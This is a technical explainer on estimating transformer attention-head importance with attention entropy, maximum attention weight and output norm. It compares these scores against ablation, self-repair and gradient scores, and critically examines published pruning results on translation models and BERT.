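# Attention entropy, maximum attention weight and output norm as estimates of attention head importance

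## What an attention head does and how its importance is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. The attention part is made up of units called heads. GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards, has 384 heads across all its layers.

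Some attention heads seem to do little. People who want a faster model look for heads they can delete, and people who want to understand a model look for the few heads responsible for a given behaviour. Both need a number for each head's importance. The direct way to get it is to remove the head and measure the effect, but that takes a separate run over the test data for every head. Attention entropy, maximum attention weight and output norm are attempts to estimate importance with less computation.

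### From tokens to a head's output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vectors that pass up through the layers as a *residual stream*. At any point in the network, a token's vector is the sum of its starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added to it. A head reads from this stream and adds its output back in.

Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It then compares the query of each token with the keys of all the tokens it may attend to:

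$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern. Row $i$ contains the attention weights for query token $i$, which sum to 1. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first row always has a weight of 1 on the first token.

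The pattern mixes the value vectors, and an output matrix $W_O$ (the output projection) turns the mixture into something the head can add to the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Below, "head output" means $r_i$ unless stated otherwise. Textbooks usually stack the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own $h_i$ independently.

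Since the weights in a row sum to 1, the head output is a weighted average of value vectors. It can't be longer than the longest of them, but it can be much shorter. For example, if a token gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose value vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 1), the head output is (0.2, 0.1). With the weights swapped, the output is (1.8, 0.9), which is nine times as long. Scores based only on the weights, such as entropy and maximum weight, are the same in both cases, although in the first the head writes almost nothing (no-op attention).

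That situation is common because a few kinds of token often draw a large share of the attention despite carrying little meaning. One is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models put in front of every input. Others are the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops, and delimiter tokens, which separate stretches of text. Delimiters include punctuation, line breaks and the separator that BERT, a 2018 language model, expects between two sentences. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that the first token can also draw a large share of the attention when it is not a BOS token, and that words such as "and" and "of" sometimes do too.

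### Importance as the effect of removal

Ablation means removing a component of a model and measuring the effect on performance. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) loosely compares it to a knockout experiment in genetics. A head's ablation effect is the difference in performance between the full model and the model without that head, where performance may be loss, accuracy or a narrower measure.

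Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally 1, and set it to 0 for the head under test. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 of 96 heads changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and the score improved for half of those 8.

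Researchers can remove a head in several ways. *Zero ablation* replaces the head's output with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over some dataset. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

These ablation methods can disagree because a head's output has a constant part (its average over a reference dataset) and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation keeps the constant part. Resample ablation also keeps the constant part, but replaces the varying part with the one from an unrelated text. So a head that adds nearly the same vector every time can look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example of the mean-ablation result, in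 which replacing the first-layer heads of a small model with their averages raised its mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Such heads may be important to someone who wants to delete them outright, but not to someone asking which heads carry information about the input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a second source of disagreement. Ablation is meant to measure the effect of deleting a component's information, but the replacement value can also disrupt later layers, either because it resembles the output for a different input or because it is inconsistent with everything else those layers receive. Li and Janson call this spoofing. They tested several ablation methods on every head and MLP layer of GPT-2-small, using a standard task in which the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Their reference was counterfactual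 ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.590 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation. When they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage, the damage for the median component was 11.1% of that under zero ablation. On their reading, most of the damage measured by zero ablation on this task is spoofing. These results cover one task on one small model, and the choice of reference is debatable because the replacement sentence shares most of its words with the original.

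Zero ablation and mean ablation can give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most tied to grade-school maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference well within the spread between runs. The choice of ablation method matters more for heads with weak effects.

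Output norm is directly related to zero ablation because it equals the distance a head's output moves when that output is set to zero. A score can therefore agree well with zero ablation and poorly with mean ablation even if both measurements are correct.

### Other heads can make up for a missing one

Even with a perfect choice of replacement, a harder problem remains, because later parts of the network often compensate for what was removed. This is called self-repair, and it is well documented in the name-completion task. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, GPT-2-small should continue with "Mary", and three heads are largely responsible for writing that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads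 take over. Removing the backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, as long as the main heads are in place, a fully dormant backup head can have the same output, gradient and single-head ablation effect as an irrelevant head. Any score computed only from those quantities on the intact model is then the same for both heads. This includes output norm and the ablation effect that output norm is supposed to predict.

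Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score (the logit) of the correct next token with how far that score falls when they resample-ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Part of it comes from a normalisation step that divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Zero ablation changes this length most.

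Researchers still disagree about how a model compensates for an ablated component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts already push against the component's signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition without switching anything on. When they varied the strength of a signal in steps, 68 of 81 downstream directions responded linearly, which fits constant opposition better than a backup that activates only after ablation. Most of those directions were not whole heads, but seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2-small behaved the same way.

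On either account, a small ablation effect does not prove that a head does nothing. The problem may be worse in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Mean-ablating the five strongest removed only 4.7% of the model's gain from repetition in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large.

### The gradient score and the three proxies

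Michel and colleagues proposed a shortcut that has since become the standard rival to beat. Instead of setting the mask $\xi_h$ to 0, they ask how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to a small change in it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

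where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output after the output projection. The absolute value stops positive and negative examples from cancelling, and they normalise the scores within each layer. One forward and one backward pass give the score for every head at once. It is a first-order estimate, so it can miss what happens when the mask goes all the way to 0.

The three proxy scores can be computed from a single forward pass over some text, without gradients, labels or a loss function. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention across tokens, so it is low when the head attends mostly to a few. Maximum attention weight is the largest weight in each row of the attention pattern, averaged over rows and inputs. Output norm is the average length of the head's output vector, and it is the only one of the three that depends on the value vectors.

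### Checking a proxy score

The most direct way to check a proxy is to ablate every head and compare the ranking by ablation effect with the ranking by the proxy. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) ablated all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium and found a correlation of −0.077 between the effects and a score meant to predict them. The test set had only 32 sequences, so noise in the ablation effects may account for part of the low correlation.

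A score can correlate highly with head importance just because it tracks depth, since heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) therefore computes the correlation within each layer and averages the results, which gives 0.72 to 0.86 for its measure of how strongly a component feeds later attention.

Removal curves test many heads together. They plot accuracy against the share of heads removed, starting with the lowest-scoring, next to a curve for heads removed at random. The random curve is essential because models can stay accurate after losing many heads. A fairer control draws the random heads from the same layers. For example, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) removes an equal number of other heads in each layer, with three random draws, and counts only the drop beyond the one these random removals cause.

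Another useful check is to remove the highest-scoring heads first. If the score identifies important heads, the model's performance should collapse quickly. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) uses this collapse to test a gradient-based score. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) tried this reversed order on a language-inference task, and it gave worse results than every alternative, including random order.

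Sandoval-Segura and colleagues summarize the removal curve by the largest share of heads that can be zeroed while accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. They choose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head may count as inactive on one text and active on another.

Removal curves and single-head ablation can give different results. Michel and colleagues pruned heads in order of their individually measured effects and in order of the gradient score, and the gradient order gave better results. This may be partly because heads compensate for one another, so a head that is expendable on its own can become necessary once other heads have been removed.

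A score can be good at finding useless heads but bad at ranking useful ones, or the reverse. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 heads do nothing. A score that puts those 10 at the bottom and orders the other 90 at random identifies every useless head, but its expected rank correlation with the true order is only about 0.27. A score that orders the 90 useful heads perfectly but places the 10 useless ones at random positions in the list has an expected correlation of about 0.81, although its bottom ten will contain only one useless head on average.

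## Computing attention entropy and maximum attention weight

Attention entropy and maximum attention weight both score a head by computing a number for each row of its attention pattern, then averaging these numbers over rows and inputs. Published versions differ mostly in the averaging, and some of these differences can change which of two heads appears more focused.

### Attention entropy

The Shannon entropy of row $i$ is

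$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. The entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens share the attention equally. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture, because it is the number of tokens that would produce the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. An entropy of 0.69 nats corresponds to two tokens and an entropy of 3.0 to about twenty.

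In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan turn these row entropies into a score for head $h$ by averaging twice:

$$\bar H(x) = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} H_i(x), \qquad E_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \bar H(x)$$

where $n_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$ and $N$ is the number of texts. The first average runs over the query rows of one text, and the second runs over the texts, so a short text counts as much as a long one. Pooling the rows of all texts would give long texts more influence. If a head's average entropy is 1 on a 10-token text and 3 on a 50-token text, the formula gives 2.0 and pooling gives 2.67.

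Some versions use only some of the rows. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models detect repeats, leaves out the rows of the start and end tokens but keeps their columns. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses only the last row, because the last token can attend to the most tokens. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) averages over one section of the text at a time, such as the question or the answer. It also replaces Shannon entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2, $-\ln\sum_j A_{ij}^2$, which reduces the influence of small weights by squaring them.

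### Maximum attention weight

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, defined a head's "confidence" while studying translation models. They took the largest attention weight in each row, excluding the end-of-sentence token, and averaged it over the tokens of a development set (text held out from training). They give this definition in words. As a formula it would be

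$$C_h = \frac{1}{\sum_x n_x}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\;\max_{j\,\neq\,\mathrm{EOS}} A_{ij}(x)$$

where EOS stands for the end-of-sentence token. This average pools tokens, so long sentences count for more than they do in Guo and Sheridan's entropy formula. For a sense of scale, the heads that Voita and colleagues found pointing to the neighbouring word all had a confidence above 0.8.

Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, used the idea to choose which heads to prune from translation models early in training. They recorded the maximum of each attention row a head produced while the model translated a development set, then averaged these values. They applied this to heads in both the encoder and the decoder (the part that writes the translation), so a decoder head that attends to the source sentence contributes one row per output word. Their definition does not exclude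 the end-of-sentence token.

The exclusion matters for heads that put most of their attention on that token. Suppose a row gives 0.7 to the end-of-sentence token, 0.2 to one word and 0.1 to another. The row's score is 0.7 in Behnke and Heafield's version and 0.2 in Voita and colleagues' version. In their definition, Voita and colleagues do not mention rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, which would raise the score to 0.67 and undo most of the exclusion's effect. Excluding such tokens is also a way to correct the scores for no-op attention, which a later section covers.

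Both original scores take the maximum of attention weights. However, Serianni and Kalita (2023), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*, give a formula for the earlier score that takes the maximum of what they elsewhere treat as the head's output, so code written from it would compute something else. They also describe Behnke and Heafield's score as an attempt to improve on the earlier one by using the softmax probabilities, which the earlier one already uses.

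### How the scores disagree on the same row

The table below applies both scores to three rows of six weights. It also gives the order-2 entropy and a top-2 entropy, which is computed from the two largest weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of attention in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, uses a top-$k$ entropy like this as a robustness check.

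| Row | Maximum weight | Entropy (nats) | Order-2 entropy | Top-2 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, then five times 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.6, then five times 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The first two rows have the same maximum weight, although the first attends to two tokens and the second to all six. Maximum weight ranks the third row as the most focused, while entropy ranks the first row as the most focused by a wide margin. Top-2 entropy ranks the first row as the least focused, because it is the only row whose two largest weights are equal.

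The first two rows show the extremes of entropy for a maximum weight of 0.5. Entropy cannot be lower than $-\ln m$, where $m$ is the maximum weight, and it is highest when the rest of the attention is spread evenly over the other tokens. With six tokens and $m = 0.5$, entropy therefore lies between 0.69 and 1.50. With 1,000 tokens it can reach 4.15, of which the 999 small weights contribute 3.80. The two scores can disagree more on long texts, where entropy depends heavily on many tiny weights that don't affect the maximum.

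### Row length, causal masks and padding

Entropy can grow with the number of tokens in a row, so many papers divide it by its maximum, the logarithm of the row length, to get a score between 0 and 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the heads of a model for tabular data on two datasets, one with 4 entries per row and the other with 35. One head in the seventh layer had a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both. Without the division, its entropy would be about 0.29 nats on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second, so the head would look more than twice as diffuse on the second.

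Dividing entropy by its maximum, $\ln n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, doesn't change the ranking of heads when all texts have the same length. When lengths differ, it can change the ranking because it gives short texts more influence on the average. For example, one head might have an entropy of 1.39 (the maximum) on a 4-token text and 1.0 on a 64-token text, while another has 0.2 and 2.5. The first head is more focused by average raw entropy (1.19 against 1.35), but the second is more focused after dividing by $\ln 4$ and $\ln 64$ (0.37 against 0.62).

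Normalisation also rests on the assumption that a head should spread its attention over more tokens as the text gets longer. A head that always splits its attention evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at any length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.39 at 6 tokens to 0.10 at 1,000. Raw entropy is therefore the more stable measure for heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens.

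In vision models and encoders, all attention rows for a given text or image have the same length. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) can therefore average the entropy over all rows and divide once by the logarithm of the number of image patches. In a model that generates text from left to right, the causal mask hides later tokens, so row $i$ has only $i$ usable entries. The first row therefore has an entropy of 0 for every head, and the entropy of the next few rows can vary only a little.

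These short rows make diffuse heads look focused. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a six-token text has an average entropy of 1.10 nats, or only 0.61 after dividing by $\ln 6$. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* avoids this by dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of positions visible to that token, so that every evenly spread row scores 1. Using this method on a whole text requires dropping the first row, where the division is 0/0. Another variant in the paper uses only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights to sum to 1. This makes long rows comparable, but it excludes the most recent tokens and keeps the first token, which is often an attention sink.

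Maximum weight also depends on text length, although researchers rarely correct for it. Under a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.41 on a six-token text and 0.05 on a 100-token text. In short texts, the early rows raise every head's score and shrink the differences between heads.

Padding causes a similar error. Programs that process several texts at once fill the shorter ones with dummy tokens so that all have the same length. If a 20-token text is padded to 100 tokens, an evenly spread encoder head that ignores the padding has an entropy of $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats. Dividing by $\ln 100$ gives 0.65 instead of 1. Including the padding tokens' rows can cause a larger error, since 80 of the 100 rows are then unrelated to the text. A head's score would also depend on which other texts were in the batch. Leaving out the padding rows and dividing by the logarithm of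 the unpadded length avoids these errors.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Entropy and maximum weight can differ depending on whether they are computed before or after averaging over inputs. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the first of two tokens in one input and on the second in another. Each row has an entropy of 0. Averaging the two attention patterns first gives the row (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, so a perfectly focused head appears to split its attention. Averaging first never lowers entropy or raises the maximum weight. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute entropy for each sample and then average.

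The same problem arises when averaging across heads. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy, which works for scoring individual tokens but can't be used to rank heads. The resulting entropy can be high even if every head in the layer is sharply focused, provided they focus on different tokens.

Averaging in the right order still hides variation across inputs. A head with an entropy of 0.2 on program code and 3.0 on ordinary prose averages 1.6 on an even mix of the two, the same as a head that scores 1.6 on everything. The first head's rank therefore depends on the mix of texts. Reporting the spread across inputs next to the mean would reveal such heads with almost no extra computation.

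Some methods also rescale the scores across heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the lowest entropy among the heads and divides by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. This keeps the order of the heads but affects the combined score, which adds the rescaled entropy to a rescaled gradient score. One head with unusually diffuse attention would push the other heads' rescaled entropies close together, and entropy would then have less influence on how the combined score ranks them.

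### Weights that round to zero

On long texts many attention weights are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The entropy formula then asks for $0 \times \ln 0$, which most programs evaluate as "not a number", and that value spreads to every average that includes it. Guo and Sheridan consider two remedies that use a small constant $\varepsilon$:

$$B = -\sum_j a_j\ln(a_j+\varepsilon), \qquad C = -\sum_j (a_j+\varepsilon)\ln(a_j+\varepsilon)$$

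Here $a_j$ are the weights of one row. They adopt $C$ and claim that it leaves the ranking of heads unchanged. They argue that entropy is continuous, so a small enough shift can't reverse the order of two rows with different entropies. They say they can't be certain of the same for $B$, but $B$ also approaches the true entropy as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the same kind of argument should apply.

The claim holds only for a "sufficiently small" $\varepsilon$, and they give no value. How small it must be depends on the gap between the two heads' entropies and on the length of the row, because $C$ adds about $-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon$ for every weight near zero. For example, a row of 1,000 weights with two weights of 0.5 and 998 zeros has an entropy of 0.69. A row of the same length with one weight of 0.93 and the remaining 0.07 spread evenly has an entropy of 0.74. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$,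 $C$ gives 1.61 for the first row and 1.54 for the second, which reverses their order. $B$ reverses it too. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the value used in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, the change to either row's entropy is negligible.

A simpler remedy is to set a term in the entropy formula to 0 whenever its weight is 0, because the term approaches zero as the weight does. This needs no constant, and many numerical libraries include a function that does it. Maximum weight does not have this problem because it does not use the small weights.

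### Entropy after heads have been removed

Researchers sometimes measure entropy again after pruning to see how the model has changed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, did this for GPT-2, which has 144 heads. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the heads, either at random or starting with those whose query weights were smallest, without further training. The table shows the entropy averaged over heads.

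| Share of heads removed | Smallest query weights first (nats) | Random (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 30% | 2.71 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 3.14 | 3.39 |
| 70% | 3.56 | 3.54 |

Over the same range, the average weight on the first token fell from 0.42 to 0.10 when the smallest heads were removed first and to 0.15 when heads were removed at random. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed a head by setting its weights to zero, including the ones that produce its queries and keys. Every query then matches every key equally well, so the softmax gives each visible token the same weight. The removed heads output nothing, but they still count toward the averages, with the highest possible entropy. The averages alone therefore don't show that the remaining heads spread their attention more widely, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the rise in entropy a structural consequence of zeroing the weights.

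If the surviving heads kept their patterns, the rise should be roughly proportional to the share of heads removed. When the smallest heads were removed first, the increases were 0.69, 1.13 and 1.55 nats. Dividing each by the share removed gives 2.3, 2.3 and 2.2 nats. These similar ratios are consistent with the removed heads accounting for most of the rise, but they don't prove it, because changes in the surviving heads could cancel out. The ratios for random removals are less regular, at 2.0, 2.7 and 2.2.

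Pruning that leaves the heads intact shows more clearly how attention responds to damage elsewhere in the model. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 70% of the MLP neurons at random, mean entropy fell to 1.48 nats and the attention weight on the first token rose to 0.55, although at 50% removal entropy was 2.05 nats, slightly above its original value. Removing neurons in order of input weight, smallest first, raised entropy by 0.17 to 0.39 nats.

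A head's entropy after removal therefore depends on how it was removed. Multiplying the head's output by zero, as Michel and colleagues did, leaves its queries and keys in place, so it still has an ordinary attention pattern. Zeroing the head's weights instead makes the pattern uniform. A pruning method that recalculates entropy after each step and treats diffuse heads as unimportant would then rank every head it had removed this way at the bottom, whether or not removing it was a good choice. Averaging over only the surviving heads, and comparing them with the same heads in the original model, avoids this problem.

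## Whether sharply focused heads matter more

People who rank heads by attention entropy or maximum attention weight usually assume that focused heads matter more than diffuse ones. They reason that a head that concentrates its attention picks out something specific, such as the subject of a verb, while a head that spreads its attention over the whole text does not. Tests only partly support this assumption, and some are hard to interpret.

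### The case for focus

When no key matches the query much better than the others, a head's attention is diffuse, and the head writes roughly the average of all the value vectors. In an encoder, where every token can attend to the whole text, a head with perfectly even attention writes the same vector for every token, so its output can't distinguish one token from another.

Averaging also tends to make the output shorter. Suppose that all the value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The length of the head output is then

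$$\lVert r_i\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}^2} = e^{-H_i^{(2)}/2}$$

where $H_i^{(2)}$ is the order-2 entropy of the row. A head that puts all its attention on one token writes a vector of length 1, and a head that spreads it evenly over 20 tokens writes one of length 0.22. Under these assumptions, zero ablation moves the focused head's output more than four times as far.

Real value vectors don't meet these conditions. A focused head with no-op attention has an output close to zero. If the value vectors share a direction, averaging them preserves the shared part, so a diffuse head can have an output with a large norm. A head may also be useful because it is diffuse. For example, a head that helps identify the language of a text would work better if it attended to many words instead of one.

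Two heads that write the same vectors into the residual stream have the same ablation effect, however different their attention patterns are, because later layers receive only what the heads write. Choi and colleagues criticise the gradient score because it can give similar values to a focused head and a diffuse head with comparable outputs. But ablating either head would also have a similar effect on the inputs used for scoring. Entropy can add information only if it helps predict how the heads behave on other inputs, or if it corrects errors in the gradient estimate.

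### Early evidence from translation models

Voita and colleagues provided the early evidence in 2019. They trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the encoder's 48 heads. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the word the model chose and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the neurons that contributed to it. A head's relevance is the total share that reaches its neurons, relative to the other heads in its layer and averaged over the words of the translations.

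In the English–Russian model, trained on film subtitles, relevance agreed with maximum attention weight "to a reasonable extent". The evidence is a visual comparison of two grids of heads, with no correlation reported. The heads that point to a neighbouring word, all with a maximum weight above 0.8, were largely the same heads that ranked highest by relevance propagation.

The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which points to rare words but had a low maximum weight. In subtitle sentences whose rarest word was outside the 500 most common, its largest weight was on the rarest word 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. So it picked out specific words without concentrating its attention on them. Pruning by maximum weight, as Behnke and Heafield did, could remove a head like this.

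Voita and colleagues identified the heads that track grammar by where their largest weight fell. In the subtitle model, the best head for finding a verb's subject pointed to it 77% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common relative position. A head can reach that accuracy with a largest weight of 0.9 or 0.3, so it can find something specific without having a high maximum weight.

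These results compare two estimates of importance, both computed on the intact model. Relevance propagation divides up the output the model produced, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform without a given head. The version used here also ignores the network's non-linear activation functions.

Voita and colleagues also removed heads, but chose them through training instead of by maximum weight. They gave each head a gate that could close, added a penalty for open gates and continued training the encoder. On subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100, with 4 of its 48 encoder heads left. On a harder collection of translated text, it stayed within 0.15 points of the full model with 10 heads left. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads for every role they had identified.

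This is good evidence that heads with an identifiable role matter. It also indirectly supports maximum weight as an estimate of importance, since the heads that point to neighbouring words have the highest maximum weights. However, the encoder kept training while heads were removed, and some heads that had pointed to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well, so the surviving heads were not quite the same as the ones whose maximum weight had been measured.

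### Removing heads from BERT by entropy

Choi and colleagues tested entropy by removing heads from BERT models fine-tuned for eight English tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP). The table shows the average score over the eight tasks, with the relative change from random removal in brackets. The unpruned models average 86.80.

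| Heads removed | Random | Entropy only | Gradient score | Gradient score and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 (+0.4%) | 86.42 (+0.9%) | 86.50 (+1.0%) |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 (−7.5%) | 84.47 (+6.1%) | 85.20 (+7.0%) |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 (−4.8%) | 79.50 (+13.8%) | 81.43 (+16.6%) |

Choi and colleagues write that the baseline in the entropy column removes the heads with the smallest entropy first, meaning the most focused ones. If so, the results at 30% and 50% support the view that focused heads matter more, because removing them did more damage than removing heads at random. The result at 10% fits less well, but no-op attention would explain why BERT did slightly better after losing its 14 or so most focused heads than after losing as many at random.

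However, the baseline's name suggests the opposite order. It is called "attention deficit", defined as one minus entropy, and the paper's general rule is to remove the heads with the lowest scores first. The most diffuse heads have the lowest deficits. If the baseline removed those first, the table would show that diffuse heads matter more than average, which contradicts the assumption. The appendix doesn't make clear which order was used.

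One result weakly favours the second reading. At 10% pruning on CoLA, the baseline and the combination of gradient and entropy have the same score (75.48) and the same share of predictions that match the unpruned model's (96.36%). When all the weight is on entropy, the combination removes diffuse heads first. The two methods would then tie if they removed the same heads, although different sets of heads can also tie by chance.

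Results also differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The table below shows changes in points with 50% of heads removed. The second column compares the entropy baseline with random removal. The third shows the effect of adding entropy to the gradient score, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Entropy only, minus random | Gradient and entropy, minus gradient |
|---|---|---|
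| SST-2 | +4.2 | +4.2 |
| CoLA | −11.0 | +10.8 |
| MRPC | −18.0 | +0.3 |
| QQP | +9.9 | +0.6 |
| STS-B | −16.4 | −1.1 |
| QNLI | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| MNLI | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| RTE | +2.2 | −0.6 |

Entropy-based removal did better than random removal on the five of eight tasks that use plain accuracy. It did much worse on the other three, which use a correlation or an F1 score. These measures can fall much further than accuracy when a model starts to give almost every input the same answer.

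That seems to have happened on CoLA, where the baseline scored exactly 50.00 at both 30% and 50%, and its predictions matched the unpruned model's on 81.21% of sentences both times. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. The reported scores are consistent with this correlation rescaled so that 0 becomes 50. If so, a score of 50 means the pruned model had stopped distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

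The reported SST-2 results are inconsistent. Removing half the heads by entropy lowers accuracy from 92.43% to 82.91%. Because the task has only two possible answers, the pruned and unpruned models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 24.7% of the reviews. But Choi and colleagues report that only 52.18% of the predictions stayed the same, which implies disagreement on 47.8%. The accuracy and agreement figures can't describe the same pruned model on the same reviews, so the entropy-only results at 50% pruning need to be treated with caution.

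### What entropy adds to a gradient score

With 50% of the heads removed, adding entropy to the gradient score raised the result from 13.8% to 16.6% above random removal. In the repeat with five seeds, the gain was 2.0 points, from 78.56 to 80.53. CoLA and SST-2 account for nearly all of this gain, as the table shows, and the other six tasks gained 0.1 points on average. With 10% to 40% of the heads removed, the average change was between −0.3 and +0.5 points.

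The largest improvements that Choi and colleagues report for BERT, 15.2% in quality and a factor of 2.04 in stability, both come from CoLA with half the heads removed. Stability is the share of predictions that match the unpruned model's, and it rose from 40.84% with the gradient score to 83.13% with their method. A model that gave every sentence the same answer would have reached about 81%, so the factor of 2.04 mostly reflects how poorly the gradient score did.

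Part of the gain may also come from tuning. The combined score is

$$\alpha\,\hat I_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat E_h)$$

where $\hat I_h$ and $\hat E_h$ are the rescaled gradient score and entropy. The heads with the lowest combined score go first. Choi and colleagues state in a footnote that they tuned $\alpha$ for each task and each pruning ratio, although the appendix describes a single value that they fixed for all experiments. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the combination gives nearly the same order as the gradient score alone. A tuned combination should therefore rarely do worse on the data used for tuning, even if entropy carries no information.

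Depth could also explain why adding entropy improved results on CoLA. The rescaled gradient scores there are 0.01 to 0.06 in the first layer and 0.59 to 1.00 in the last, so pruning by gradient removes heads mostly from the bottom of the network upwards. Adding entropy spreads the removals across layers. Almost any second score that doesn't rise with depth would have a similar effect, and so would normalising the gradient score within each layer, as Michel and colleagues did. Without a comparison against the layer-normalised score, it isn't clear whether the improvement came from keeping focused heads or from removing fewer heads from the lower layers.

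The heatmaps of combined scores also suggest that higher entropy raised a head's score on some tasks and lowered it on others. The gradient scores in the first layer are close to zero, so the combined scores there come almost entirely from entropy. The four first-layer heads with the highest combined scores on CoLA (heads 2, 3, 10 and 11) have the four lowest on QNLI, the task of judging whether a passage answers a question. Head 10, for example, scores 0.40 on CoLA and 0.09 on QNLI, while head 0 scores 0.01 on CoLA and 0.53 on QNLI.

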